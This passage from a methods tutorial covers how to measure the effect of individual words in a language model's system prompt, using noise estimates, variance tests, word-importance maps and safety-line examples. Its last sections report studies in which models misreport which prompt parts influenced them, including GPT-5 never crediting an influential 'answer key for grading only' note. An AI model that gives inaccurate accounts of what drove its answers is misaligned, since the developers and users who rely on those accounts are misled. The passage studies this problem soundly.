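Extra runs of the masked versions can't correct this error, because it lies in the baseline. Generating a separate baseline for each word would keep one baseline's error from affecting every score, but it would take more runs. Giving the shared baseline more runs than each masked version would take fewer runs than that. For a fixed total number of runs, the errors are smallest when the baseline gets about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each masked version, where $k$ is the number of words tested. For seven words, that is about 2.6 times as many. The false pattern caused by this error changes when the tester generates a new baseline, unlike the one from unequal noise.

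Some scoring functions use a shared baseline even when the tester doesn't calculate an average. In their experiments, Naudot and colleagues score each reply by how close its meaning is to that of one reply from the full prompt. If that reply is unusual, its peculiarities affect the score of every combination.

### Scoring one fixed reply

A tester can avoid sampling noise by scoring one fixed reply. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does this when it compares a reply's probability with and without the information from one prompt token. The reply is either the one the model gives at temperature 0 or the most frequent of 500 sampled replies. The model then processes exactly those tokens instead of generating new ones, so repeating the calculation gives the same score, apart from rounding differences.

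Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain a single token of the reply at a time. Their score for each prompt token combines three measurements:

- how strongly the model's attention layers can pass information from the prompt token to the point where the model predicts the chosen token
- how sharply the chosen token's log-probability curves as the model's internal representation of the prompt token changes
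- how much masking the prompt token changes the probabilities of all the tokens that could appear at that point.

The third measurement is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

$$D = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{P_{\text{masked}}(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ with the full prompt, and $P_{\text{masked}}(t)$ is its probability with the prompt token masked. Suppose "grams" has probability 0.8 and "cups" has probability 0.2 with the full prompt, but masking "metric" changes both to 0.5. Then $D$ is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If masking changes nothing, $D$ is exactly 0, so this part of the score has no noise floor.

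Pramanik and colleagues report that their scores remain stable when the settings for generating text change. This is partly because temperature affects which token the model picks, and in this method the token is already fixed. The scores can still vary slightly between repetitions because the method uses random vectors to estimate the curvature. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used on closed models.

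Both methods have a drawback: the result applies only to the chosen reply. Suppose the model gives either a short or a long answer to a query. With "concisely" in the prompt, the short answer has a probability of 0.7 and the long one 0.3. With the word unknown, these probabilities are reversed. The probabilistic attribution score of "concisely" is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85, for the short answer and −0.85 for the long one. Each score is correct and exactly repeatable for its own reply, but a developer who generates a new reply each time will sometimes get one score and sometimes the other, because the choice of reply is random.

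Averaging the scores over many sampled replies would describe the query more generally, but it would also reintroduce sampling noise. The exception is a query where only one token of the reply matters, as in Mohammadi's test of whether a model chooses the cheaper flight. The probability of that token is then the expected score, so a tester can calculate the per-query effect without generating any replies.

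## How to separate dependence on the query from noise

If "concisely" shortens the replies to one query by 100 words and the replies to another by 20, the difference may be real or due to chance. A tester can tell which by estimating how much the effects would vary by chance alone and checking whether the measured effects vary more than that.

The steps are to sample the queries, fix the scoring function and the masking rule, run every version of the prompt on every query several times, calculate a signed effect for each query, subtract the noise and test what is left, and confirm the result on new queries. The example below uses invented numbers to test the word "concisely" in the prompt "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python", with word count as the score, 20 queries and three runs per version. The lengths of replies to the same prompt and query have a standard deviation of 40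 words.

### Sampling the queries

A random sample of real queries shows how much the word's effect varies in actual use, but it can miss rare kinds of query. A kind that makes up 5% of queries has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 20. It helps to add some queries on which the word should have a different effect, such as ones that already ask for a short answer.

The tester needs to analyze the added queries separately, because treating them as part of the random sample will exaggerate the spread. The tester can still include them in the average effect by weighting them to match real use. If small changes in the weights change the average a lot, the tester needs a better estimate of the query mix.

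Twenty queries from four conversations contain less information than twenty from different users, because the word probably has similar effects within a conversation. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* does not correct its noise estimates for such clusters of similar queries, and lists this as a limitation. A simple check is to leave out one conversation at a time and see whether the result holds.

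### Fixing the scoring function and the masking rule

The tester should choose both before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to try several combinations and keep the most striking one.

Whether a word's effect varies with the query can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose "concisely" halves the length of every reply. It then removes 50 words from a 100-word reply and 400 from an 800-word reply, so its effect in words depends on the query. On a logarithmic scale, the effect is about −0.69 for both. A developer who cares about reading time needs the effect in words, while one who wants to know whether the instruction has a consistent effect may prefer the logarithmic scale. If the effects grow in proportion to the query's average reply length, the query dependence may disappear on a logarithmic scale.

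Masking rules also have different drawbacks. Replacing a word with an underscore keeps its place but may confuse the model, while deleting it can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Masking a word that should have no effect, such as "and", helps reveal damage from the masking itself. Repeating part of the test with a different rule is another check.

A scoring function can also fail on some versions of a prompt. Messing tested five wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. One wording omitted the request to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it broke off before giving an answer. Messing excluded that wording. Including it and counting the incomplete replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompt wording from 2.7% to 70%. Reading a few replies from each version is usually enough to catch such a problem.

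### Running the crossed design

In a crossed design, the tester runs every version of the prompt on every query. With two versions, 20 queries and three runs of each combination, this takes 120 replies.

Using the same queries for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the average reply length has a standard deviation of 150 words from query to query. If the tester used 20 queries for one version and 20 different ones for the other, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 48 words. In the example, where both versions share the same 20 queries, the standard error is 10 words, because the differences in length between queries cancel out.

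Wang gives a similar comparison for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If two models answer each question once and the analysis doesn't match their answers by question, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Either matching the answers or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The tester should run the two versions in random order, so that a change on the provider's servers doesn't look like an effect of the word. Another useful check is to include a second copy of the original prompt and treat it as a masked version. The copy's average effect should be close to zero, and its per-query effects should vary only as much as chance predicts. If they vary more, something is wrong with the noise estimate or the test conditions.

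### Calculating the effects and subtracting the noise

For each query, the tester averages the scores for each version of the prompt, then subtracts the average without the word from the average with it, keeping the sign. If the replies to one query have 150, 120 and 135 words with "concisely" and 210, 180 and 240 words without it, the averages are 135 and 210, and the effect is −75. Averaging first avoids most of the noise floor that comes from taking absolute differences between single replies.

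Suppose the 20 effects average −60 words, with a variance of 2,025 (a standard deviation of 45 words). Most of them would lie between about −150 and +30 words, and a developer might conclude that the word's effect varies greatly from query to query.

Part of this spread is noise. Each average of three replies has a noise variance of $s^2/3$, and an effect is the difference between two such averages, so its noise variance is

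$$\frac{2s^2}{3} = \frac{2 \times 40^2}{3} \approx 1{,}067$$

Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves $2{,}025 - 1{,}067 = 958$, the estimated variance of the real effects, so a little under half of the observed variance is real. The corresponding standard deviation is about 31 words. If the subtraction gives a negative number, as it often will when the word has the same effect on every query, the best estimate of the real variance is zero.

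The value of $s$ should come from the spread of the replies within each combination of prompt and query, pooled over all 40 combinations. Repeating the whole test several times and comparing the overall averages gives a much less precise estimate. Wang simulated both approaches with 100 questions and five runs of each, and the variance of the noise estimate was about 500 times as large when it came from the five overall averages.

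### Testing what remains

Even if the word had the same effect on every query, the observed variance would sometimes exceed 1,067 by chance. A chi-squared test shows how often it would be at least as large as 2,025. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(20-1) \times 2{,}025}{1{,}067} \approx 36.1$$

With 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of queries, the p-value is about 0.01. This is fairly good evidence that the effect of "concisely" depends on the query. The size of the dependence is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the real spread runs from about 10 to 57 words.

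The test assumes that the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation $s$ that is known in advance and the same for all queries. If the tester estimates $s$ from the same 120 replies and again gets 40, the appropriate test is an F-test, and the p-value rises to about 0.025. If $s$ were 10 words for half of the queries and 56 for the other half, chance would produce a spread this large about 4% of the time, even though the average noise variance would be about the same.

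A permutation test avoids assuming equal or known noise. It uses the replies themselves to show what chance can do:

1. Subtract the average effect from every score obtained with the word present. Here this means adding 60 words to each, so that the two versions have the same overall average.
2. For each query, shuffle its six scores and assign three to each version at random.
3. Recalculate the 20 effects and their variance.
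4. Repeat the shuffling $B$ times and count how often the variance is at least as large as the observed one. If this happens $c$ times, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

Shuffling within each query preserves that query's noise level. Omitting the first step would hide real query dependence, because the word's average effect would become part of the shuffled variation. In the example, the shuffled variances would average about 1,960 instead of 1,240, and the observed variance of 2,025 would look ordinary.

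*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the same formula for the p-value in a related test. Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. The permutation test assumes that the word shifts the scores without changing how much they vary. If "concisely" also makes replies more uniform in length, the p-value is only approximate.

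### Confirming the result on new queries

Suppose the tester notices that the word shortens replies most when users ask for instructions. With 20 queries and many possible ways to group them, some pattern will nearly always appear by chance. The tester should write down the pattern as a prediction, then test it on new queries, some that ask for instructions and some that don't.

The largest measured effects will usually shrink when the queries are rerun. For example, an effect of −150 words for one query is 90 words below the average of −60. Only about 47% of the variance among the measured effects is real, so the best estimate of that query's true effect is −60 − 0.47 × 90, or about −102 words. Rerunning the original queries can check this estimate, but new queries are needed to test whether the pattern extends beyond the first sample.

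### How many queries, how many runs and what it costs

More queries and more runs help in different ways. The table is based on an assumed real spread of 31 words. The last column gives the chance that the chi-squared test detects that spread at the 5% level.

| Queries | Runs per version | Replies | Standard error of the average effect | Chance of detecting query dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
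| 10 | 6 | 120 | 12.2 words | 74% |
| 20 | 3 | 120 | 10.1 words | 67% |
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 8.3 words | No noise estimate |
| 20 | 6 | 240 | 8.6 words | 93% |
| 40 | 3 | 240 | 7.1 words | 89% |

If the tester only wants to estimate the average effect, the best use of 120 replies is one run on each of 60 queries. But with a single run per query, the tester can't estimate the noise, and so can't tell how much of the variation between queries is real. Three runs per query is a reasonable compromise, though with a 67% chance of detecting query dependence, a non-significant result is weak evidence against it.

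Testing every word takes many generations. A 50-word prompt has 51 versions, including the original, so running each version three times on 20 queries takes 3,060 generations. Every comparison uses the original prompt, so running it 21 times per query instead of three lowers the noise variance of each effect from 1,067 to about 610, with only 12% more generations.

Testing 50 words also produces false alarms. If none of them had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one passed the 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.001, which the result for "concisely" would not pass. That result would count only if the tester had chosen the word beforehand or confirmed the result with new data. A permutation test with 500 shuffles could not pass either, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Rauba and colleagues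 give a formula for how many more replies are needed to offset such a correction. For 50 words and an 80% chance of detection, the tester would need about 2.2 times as many replies.

Masking sections before words, as Hackmann and colleagues suggested for long prompts, reduces both problems. If the 50 words form five sections of ten, testing the sections takes 360 generations. If only one section matters, testing its ten words with new baseline replies takes another 660, for a total of 1,020. If two sections matter, the total is 1,620. The word tests need new baseline replies because an unusual first baseline could make a section seem important and, if reused, make each of its words seem important too.

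The effects of words within a section can cancel out. A section should therefore go on to the second stage if either its average effect or its real spread across queries is large. This still misses words whose effects cancel out on every query, so it is sensible to also test a few random words from the rejected sections.

### Comparing whole replies

All of this requires a scoring function. Distribution-based sensitivity analysis, the method that Rauba and colleagues propose in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compares the overall meaning of replies instead. It works as follows:

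1. Generate a set of replies to the unchanged prompt. The published code generates 40 by default.
2. Replace one word with a close substitute and generate a second set. The researchers had GPT-4 suggest substitutes, such as "Accused" for "Defendant".
3. Use another model to convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets, $E = 2A - B - C$. Here $A$ is the average distance between a reply in one set and a reply in the other, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within the first and second sets.
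5. Shuffle the replies between the sets many times to see how often chance produces an energy distance at least as large.
6. Repeat this for other substitutes and for every place where the word occurs, then average the energy distances and the p-values.

If $A$ is 0.30, $B$ is 0.20 and $C$ is 0.22, the energy distance is 0.18. If the substitution has no effect, all three averages should be about equal and the energy distance close to zero. The variation among replies to the unchanged prompt gives the null distribution, the range of results to expect from chance alone.

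This comparison with chance is an advantage over an importance score alone. Rauba and colleagues added roles to a healthcare question in their paper on hypothesis testing, which uses a different distance. For GPT-4, four medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant, while the role of comedian had a significant effect of 0.32. Without a null distribution, a reader might have taken the 0.20 for a real effect.

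However, a low score from replacing a word doesn't mean that a developer can safely remove it, because replacement and masking can have different effects. Swapping "concisely" for "briefly" may change nothing even if deleting "concisely" would double the length of every reply.

The method also compares pairs of replies, and these pairs overlap. Forty replies form 780 pairs, and each reply belongs to 39 of them, so one unusual reply affects many distances. The main version of the method handles this correctly by shuffling whole replies and recalculating every distance. An alternative in the appendix shuffles two lists of numbers. If those numbers are pairwise similarities, the p-values will be too small, because the test treats overlapping pairs as independent. For example, if each reply in a pair accounts for 20% of the variance in similarity and each set has 40 replies, a comparison of average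 similarities would produce false alarms for about 40% of words that have no effect, instead of 5%.

Averaging the p-values is a more serious weakness, because the average isn't necessarily a valid p-value, as *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) explains. Suppose two p-values add up to 0.1 whenever the first is below 0.1, and are equal otherwise. Each is valid on its own, but their average is 0.05 or less in 10% of cases. Doubling the average always gives a valid p-value, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) includes a proof that no smaller factor works in general.

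In this method, averaging the p-values will more often hide real effects. The algorithm generates new baseline replies for each substitute, so the p-values for a useless word are roughly independent. With three substitutes, their average would fall below 0.05 only about once in 1,800 tests. If a word's substitutes give p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.43, although one substitution clearly changed the replies. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, gives 0.003.

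In a medical example, Rauba and colleagues found that none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect and concluded that the model was stable. That conclusion is too strong, because the average p-value can be high even when a word has a strong effect.

Separate tests on two queries also don't show whether a word's effect differs between them. If "concisely" has an effect of −60 words with a p-value of 0.03 on one query and −45 words with a p-value of 0.12 on another, only the first is significant, but the effects differ by only 15 words. Showing that the effect depends on the query requires testing the difference between the two effects.

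The same paper's comparison of models has a similar gap. Correlations between different models' word rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, which the researchers attribute to differences between the models. But noise is hard to rule out without knowing how well one model's ranking agrees with its own ranking in a second test. The correlations did become steadier with more replies.

### Splitting the variance into shares

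Generalizability theory is a more general way to separate the sources of variation. The tester estimates the variance due to each source in a crossed design, then uses the estimates to predict how precise other designs would be. The theory's main measure of reliability is real variance divided by the sum of real variance and noise variance. For the per-query effects of "concisely", this is 958 / 2,025, or 0.47. Raising it to 0.8 would take 14 runs per version.

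In Kishore's simulated ratings of English learners' requests, run-to-run noise made up 6.7% of the variance of a single rating, and disagreement between models about particular requests made up 9.5%. Rating each request five times with one model and one set of instructions raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, because repeated runs can't average out disagreement between models. Four ratings spread over two models and two sets of instructions raised reliability to 0.88.

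Kishore also shows how imprecise a variance estimate from only a few cases can be. The estimated variance in overall strictness across three models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A test of query dependence with three or four queries would have the same problem.

Percentages from such analyses are easy to misread because the same source of variation can account for very different shares of different quantities. The next table uses the "concisely" example again, with the same assumed standard deviation of 150 words between queries.

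| Source of variation | Share of the variance of single replies | Share of the variance of one version's mean over 20 queries | Share of the variance of measured per-query effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 89% | 97% | – |
| Word | 4% | – | – |
| Word-by-query | 1% | 1% | 47% |
| Run noise | 6% | 2% | 53% |

The word's real effect on reply length averages −60 words, with a standard deviation of 31 words across queries. The word-by-query term explains only 1% of the variance because replies to different queries vary so much in length for other reasons. A developer who saw only that percentage might overlook how much the word's effect depends on the query.

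The shares that Messing reports, including the 43.8% for the choice of judge on a safety benchmark, are shares of the variance of the benchmark's overall mean. Run noise was a large part of the variation for single items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the mean, because averaging reduces each source by a different amount. With 141 items, five prompt wordings, three judges and eight repetitions, the calculation divides the variance between items by 141 and the run noise by 16,920.

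Prompt wording also contributed less than 0.5% there, so the wordings barely changed the overall mean, but large changes on individual items could have cancelled out.

Messing's advice on spending money is also about estimating a mean. Using three prompts and three judges without repetition reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using all the prompts, judges and repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only another 5%. Repetition was poor value for estimating a mean, but testers need it to measure query dependence.

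In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions in ways that kept the meaning, such as adding typos or extra spaces, and ran each model only once on each version. They split the variance in whether answers were correct into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and over 25% for the commercial ones.

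With one run per version, that part also contains run noise. Suppose wording has no effect, and a model always gets half of the questions right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the others right. The variance between versions would still make up 67% of the total. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figure an upper bound on the variance due to wording. The figure also combines changes that affect all questions equally with changes that affect only some, so it doesn't measure query dependence even where noise is low.

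Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times. They attribute only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in scores on individual items to "repeat" effects. A repeat effect here seems to mean that a whole run went better or worse than the others. If a model gets one question right and another wrong in the first run, and the reverse in the second, the two runs have the same average, and the change is counted in the unexplained remainder. That remainder was 24.8% of the variance when the researchers compared strategies and 26.7% when they compared models, and it probably consists largely of run noise on single items. A per-query effect contains this kind of noise, so repeated runs are still worthwhile even though the repeat effects are small.

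## How to judge a single explanation of a prompt

Word importance scores often reach a reader as a coloured map, which is the text of the system prompt with darker shading for higher scores. Suppose a tool draws such a map for "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python". It uses one query, "How do I rename 500 files?", and generates one reply for the full prompt and one for each masked version. The reply to the full prompt has 130 words. The other lengths, all invented, are as follows:

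| Masked word | Length of reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 118 | 12 |
| concisely | 210 | 80 |
| and | 141 | 11 |
| always | 125 | 5 |
| suggest | 96 | 34 |
| using | 133 | 3 |
| Python | 152 | 22 |

The scores on this map could all be due to chance, even though "concisely" gets the darkest shade, as most people would expect. If the lengths of replies to this query have a standard deviation of 40 words, a word with no effect has an expected score of 45, and six of the seven words score less than that. "Concisely" scores 80, but if none of the seven words had any effect and the lengths were normally distributed, at least one word would still score 80 or more about 57% of the time.

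The map therefore correctly records eight replies and gives a reason to test "concisely" further, but its ordering of the other words means almost nothing. It can't show that "concisely" shortened this reply, let alone that it shortens replies to other queries.

A map based on the token probabilities of one fixed reply would support a firmer claim, but only about that reply's exact wording.

### Questions to ask about a map

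The reader should ask which queries the tester used and how the tester chose them. If the tester made maps for thirty queries and published the most striking one, the map probably exaggerates the effects. The colours can also exaggerate them, because some tools give the darkest shade to the highest score, however low it is. A map of seven useless words would then look as vivid as any other.

The number of runs matters because a score is hard to interpret without its noise floor. If the tester doesn't report the floor, the scores of words like "and" give a rough estimate of it, although any one of those scores is very noisy.

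It also matters whether the scores are signed or absolute. In the example, removing "concisely" made the reply longer and removing "suggest" made it shorter, but both words are shaded as if they had the same kind of effect. A developer who wants shorter replies would have reason to keep "concisely" and remove "suggest".

The masking rule determines which prompt the tester tried. Replacing "suggest" with an underscore gives "always _ using Python", which the model may treat as a blank to fill in. Deleting the word gives "always using Python", which still reads as an instruction. If the developer is considering deleting a word, the tester should delete it rather than replace it with an underscore.

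The hardest test of the map is whether it predicts what happens when someone deletes the word and tries new queries. The earlier example of "concisely" shows how hard this is. The word's average effect was −60 words, its real effects had a standard deviation of 31 words across queries, and replies to the same query had a standard deviation of 40 words. The table shows the typical error in a prediction for one new query (the root mean square error), assuming the tester keeps the signs.

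| Basis of the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Assuming that the word has no effect | 68 words |
| One query, one run per version | 72 words |
| One query, three runs per version | 55 words |
| One query, very many runs | 44 words |
| Average over 20 queries, three runs per version | 33 words |

A map from one query and one run predicts the effect of "concisely" on a new query slightly worse than assuming that the word does nothing, although its effect is large. More runs reduce the error, but even unlimited runs on one query leave an error of 44 words, because the next query is different. Averaging over 20 queries brings the error close to 31 words, the lowest possible for a prediction that ignores what the new query is about.

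### Averages for developers, per-query effects for the people affected

A developer has to put the same system prompt before every query, so they need to know which whole prompt works better across all the queries the product receives. People who prefer averages can also point out that per-query effects are noisy, and that anyone who looks at enough queries will find a dramatic effect.

Editing a prompt in response to single complaints can also harm other users. In the invented Python example, the word "Python" raises the share of replies that mention Python from 5% to 20% for users who want only JavaScript, and one of those users could reasonably complain. But deleting the word would cut the share from 95% to 40% for users who want to rename files, and the developer may want Python suggested to them.

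On the other side, a person who has received a bad reply wants to know what caused it, and they can't learn that from a word's average effect over other people's queries. They may even draw the wrong conclusion from the average, since a word that improves most replies can spoil a few. Another argument for per-query effects is that the average changes with the mix of queries.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different decisions. Using one kind of score for the other decision causes problems, especially for instructions that rarely matter but are very important when they do.

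### A line that matters on one query in 200

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant has this line in its system prompt: "If someone may have taken too much medicine, give the poison helpline number first." One query in 200 describes such a situation. On those queries, 95% of replies are acceptable with the line and 5% without it, so the per-query effect is 0.9. On all other queries the line has no effect. Its average effect is

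$$\frac{1}{200} \times 0.9 = 0.0045$$

A tester who draws 20 queries at random will probably not see even that. The chance that the sample contains no overdose query is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{20} \approx 0.90$$

In nine out of ten samples, the line seems to have no effect. Most of the other samples contain exactly one overdose query, which makes the average effect look like 0.045, ten times its true value. More runs don't help, because they repeat the same 20 queries. Testing whether the effect depends on the query doesn't help either, because the effect usually doesn't vary within the sample.

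The tester needs 598 random queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one overdose query. Even then, if 90% of the replies to ordinary queries are acceptable with or without the line, an average effect of 0.0045 will be hard to distinguish from random variation in those replies. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 70,000 queries, each run once with the line and once without. But if the tester writes ten overdose queries, about nine or ten replies will be acceptable with the line and none or one without it.

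Now suppose the developer deletes the line because its average effect was close to zero. If the assistant receives 100,000 queries a day, about 450 more people a day get an unacceptable reply to an overdose question. The average would badly mislead an investigator looking into one of these replies, but the rates for overdose questions show that the deletion was very likely the cause. Without the line, 95 of every 100 replies to these questions are unacceptable, and with it only 5 would be. The deletion therefore caused at least 90 of the 95 unacceptable replies, or about 95%.

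This mistake is especially likely with safety instructions because many of them exist for rare situations. Suppose a prompt has ten such lines, each relevant to a different 0.5% of queries. Each line will probably look useless in a test with 20 random queries, but deleting all ten would affect 5% of queries. A developer who prunes a prompt by average score will tend to remove these lines.

Keeping a safety line is not always right, though. The line might also make the assistant too cautious and lower the share of acceptable replies to ordinary queries by 1 percentage point. Its average effect would then be 0.0045 − 0.00995, or about −0.005, which favours deletion. This calculation treats a missing helpline number as no worse than an overcautious answer about cough syrup. If a bad reply to an overdose question is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a bad reply to an ordinary query, the developer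 should keep the line. A weighted average still gives one number for the whole prompt, but it reflects the severity of each failure.

A developer testing a line should first find out what it is for, then write queries that call for it. If the model handles those queries equally well without the line, the developer has a good reason to delete it. That reason applies only to that model, so the queries are worth keeping to test the next one. If nobody knows what the line is for, a low average score is weak evidence that it is safe to remove. A line that shows no effect on 20 random queries could still matter on up to about 14% of queries (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), even if a single run per query were enough to reveal one.

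### When two methods disagree about the same prompt

The pharmacy's prompt might contain a second line, "Treat any possible overdose as an emergency." Suppose either line alone is enough, so 95% of replies to overdose questions are acceptable with one line or both, and 5% are acceptable with neither.

Leave-one-out gives each line a score of 0, because the other line still does the work. The Shapley value of each line is

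$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.95-0.05)+(0.95-0.95)\bigr] = 0.45$$

One map leaves both lines pale and the other shades both, although the model, query and rates are identical. Neither map is wrong. The developer can safely delete either line but not both, so it is dangerous to use leave-one-out scores to delete several lines at once. The simplest safeguard is to test the final shortened prompt as a whole, again with queries that call for the deleted lines.

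Leave-one-out can also give a word a higher score than its Shapley value when two words work only together. In the cooking example, "round" works only alongside "metric", so leave-one-out gives "round" a score of 1, twice its Shapley value.

Methods also give different results in tests on real models. Jain and Wallace found only a weak relation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it, and Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same task in two ways and got quite different results. Neither finding shows how much two masking methods would differ on a system prompt.

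However, noise can make two methods appear to disagree. If each method's scores correlate at only 0.5 with its own scores from a second test, two methods that measure the same thing will also correlate at about 0.5. Running each method twice helps distinguish noise from real disagreement. The disagreement is real if each method's scores correlate much better between its own two runs than with the other method's scores. In that case, the better method for a planned deletion is the one that more accurately predicts the deletion's effect on new queries.

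### Asking the model which parts mattered

A model's own account of which words influenced its reply is often wrong, even though it usually sounds reasonable and is easier to get than measurements.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* compared models' answers to such questions with the effects of removing parts of the prompt. In the jigsaw puzzle example, removing the part that asked for the time in hours changed all five answers. The prompt also contained an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 had ignored that instruction in all five original answers, and removing it changed nothing. Yet when asked which of the three parts had mattered most, the model chose that instruction. A person reading the prompt might easily make the same mistake.

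Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.812 out of 1 on this task, but the scoring is generous. By default, the benchmark generates only one answer for each version of the prompt and accepts any part that ties for the largest effect. If the answer stays the same whichever part is removed, all three parts tie and any choice counts as correct. For example, if this happened for 60% of prompts and the others had one part with the largest effect, random guessing would score 0.73.

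To correct for this, the researchers also calculate a skill score, which is the model's score minus what it would get by always naming the same part. On this task, the skill scores of three smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) ranged from −0.03 to 0.03, so their answers contained almost no information about the particular prompt. Across nine tasks of this general kind, the best of 18 models averaged a skill score of only 0.147.

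Strong models also fail to predict how a small addition to a prompt will change their answers. The researchers took an arithmetic problem about two people's combined weight, with the answer 623, and added a note that gave one person's recorded weight as a pound less than the calculation implied. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the note would not change their answer, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was right in seven of ten runs.

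Training can improve these reports. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's skill at picking the most influential part from 0.03 to 0.14. But the improvement may not come from insight into the model's own workings. In one comparison, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself did. In another, however, two models each predicted their own behaviour better.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can report which information in a system prompt affected their answers. They gave models trivia questions along with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, and asked them to end each reply by naming any information the answer depended on. The information counted as influential if the model gave that answer with it, but in at most one of four replies without it. It counted as not influential if at least three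 of the four replies without it gave the same answer anyway. A good report names the information if it was influential and leaves it out if it was not.

In one test, the system prompt contained the note "Answer key for this session (for grading only)", followed by an answer. GPT-5 credited the note in none of the 8 cases where it was influential, and GPT-5 mini in none of 14. The words "for grading only" may have made both models less likely to mention it. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the note in 92% of the 40 cases where it was influential, and never when it had no influence.

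But when a plainer note stated the answer as context, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the note in 100% of the cases where it was influential and 96% of the cases where it was not. Only the wording of the note had changed, yet the model's reports had become almost useless for telling the two kinds of case apart. So a developer who has checked the model's reports on one instruction cannot assume they are reliable for the next.

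Zhou and colleagues then trained open models to report more accurately which information had influenced their replies. They used repeated replies to determine whether each piece of information had been influential, corrected the final line of the model's own replies to match, and trained the model on the corrected replies. The training used users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential items that the model credits and the share of other items that it leaves out, so guessing scores 0.50. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for users' suggestions, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt.

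The request for a report mentioned information from the user, documents or passages, so the model might have interpreted it as excluding system prompts. Zhou and colleagues added system prompts to the list, but the trained model still credited only 34% to 37% of influential system-prompt notes. The training examples included no such notes, and adding some might help. Three other trained models also made little or no progress, with balanced accuracy on system-prompt notes changing by at most 0.06 and ending between 0.50 and 0.68. Learning to report other kinds of influence therefore doesn't guarantee accurate reports about a system prompt.

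Rerunning the query without the information works much better. One such reply matched the labels, which were based on four of these replies, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is slightly too high because the reply was one of the four. Zhou and colleagues point out that a user who has only one reply can't do this, and that removing part of a system prompt may change the task itself. A developer can usually rerun the query, so they have little reason to rely on the model's explanation.

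A model's ratings of importance also vary from run to run. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked six Llama and Qwen models to rate how useful each survey question would be for predicting people's answers to another question. They repeated the ratings 100 times for most models and 30 times for the two largest. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The models' average values were between 0.25 and 0.5.

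Kendall's $W$ is easier to interpret as an average correlation between pairs of rankings. With $m$ rankings and no ties, the average is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

For 100 rankings, the values of 0.25 and 0.5 correspond to average correlations of about 0.24 and 0.49, so a single ranking is a poor guide to what the same model would produce next time. Consistency also depended on the question, with the largest Llama model reproducing its ranking almost perfectly for some survey questions but not for others.

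These models were ranking survey questions, not words in their own prompts, so the evidence is indirect. But the study is still relevant to word importance because Fröhling and colleagues tested whether the ratings worked. They averaged the ratings over all the runs and used the five highest-rated survey questions to describe each person to the model. The model's predictions were worse than when they chose the five questions by simple correlations in the survey data. Averaging had removed much of the noise, so inconsistency alone doesn't explain the poor result.

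A model's explanation can still help a developer choose which lines to test. A developer with a 2,000-word prompt could ask the model several times which lines might have caused a bad reply, then remove those lines one at a time and rerun the query. A line's absence from the model's answers is not evidence that the line is harmless.

### What the attribution impossibility result covers

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a mathematical proof that seems to rule out trustworthy importance rankings. The paper studies models that predict from tables of data with correlated inputs. For example, a credit model might use both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Because the two carry overlapping information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, while another run on the same data produces one that relies mainly on the debt-to-income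 ratio.

They proved that no ranking of the inputs can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one input than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
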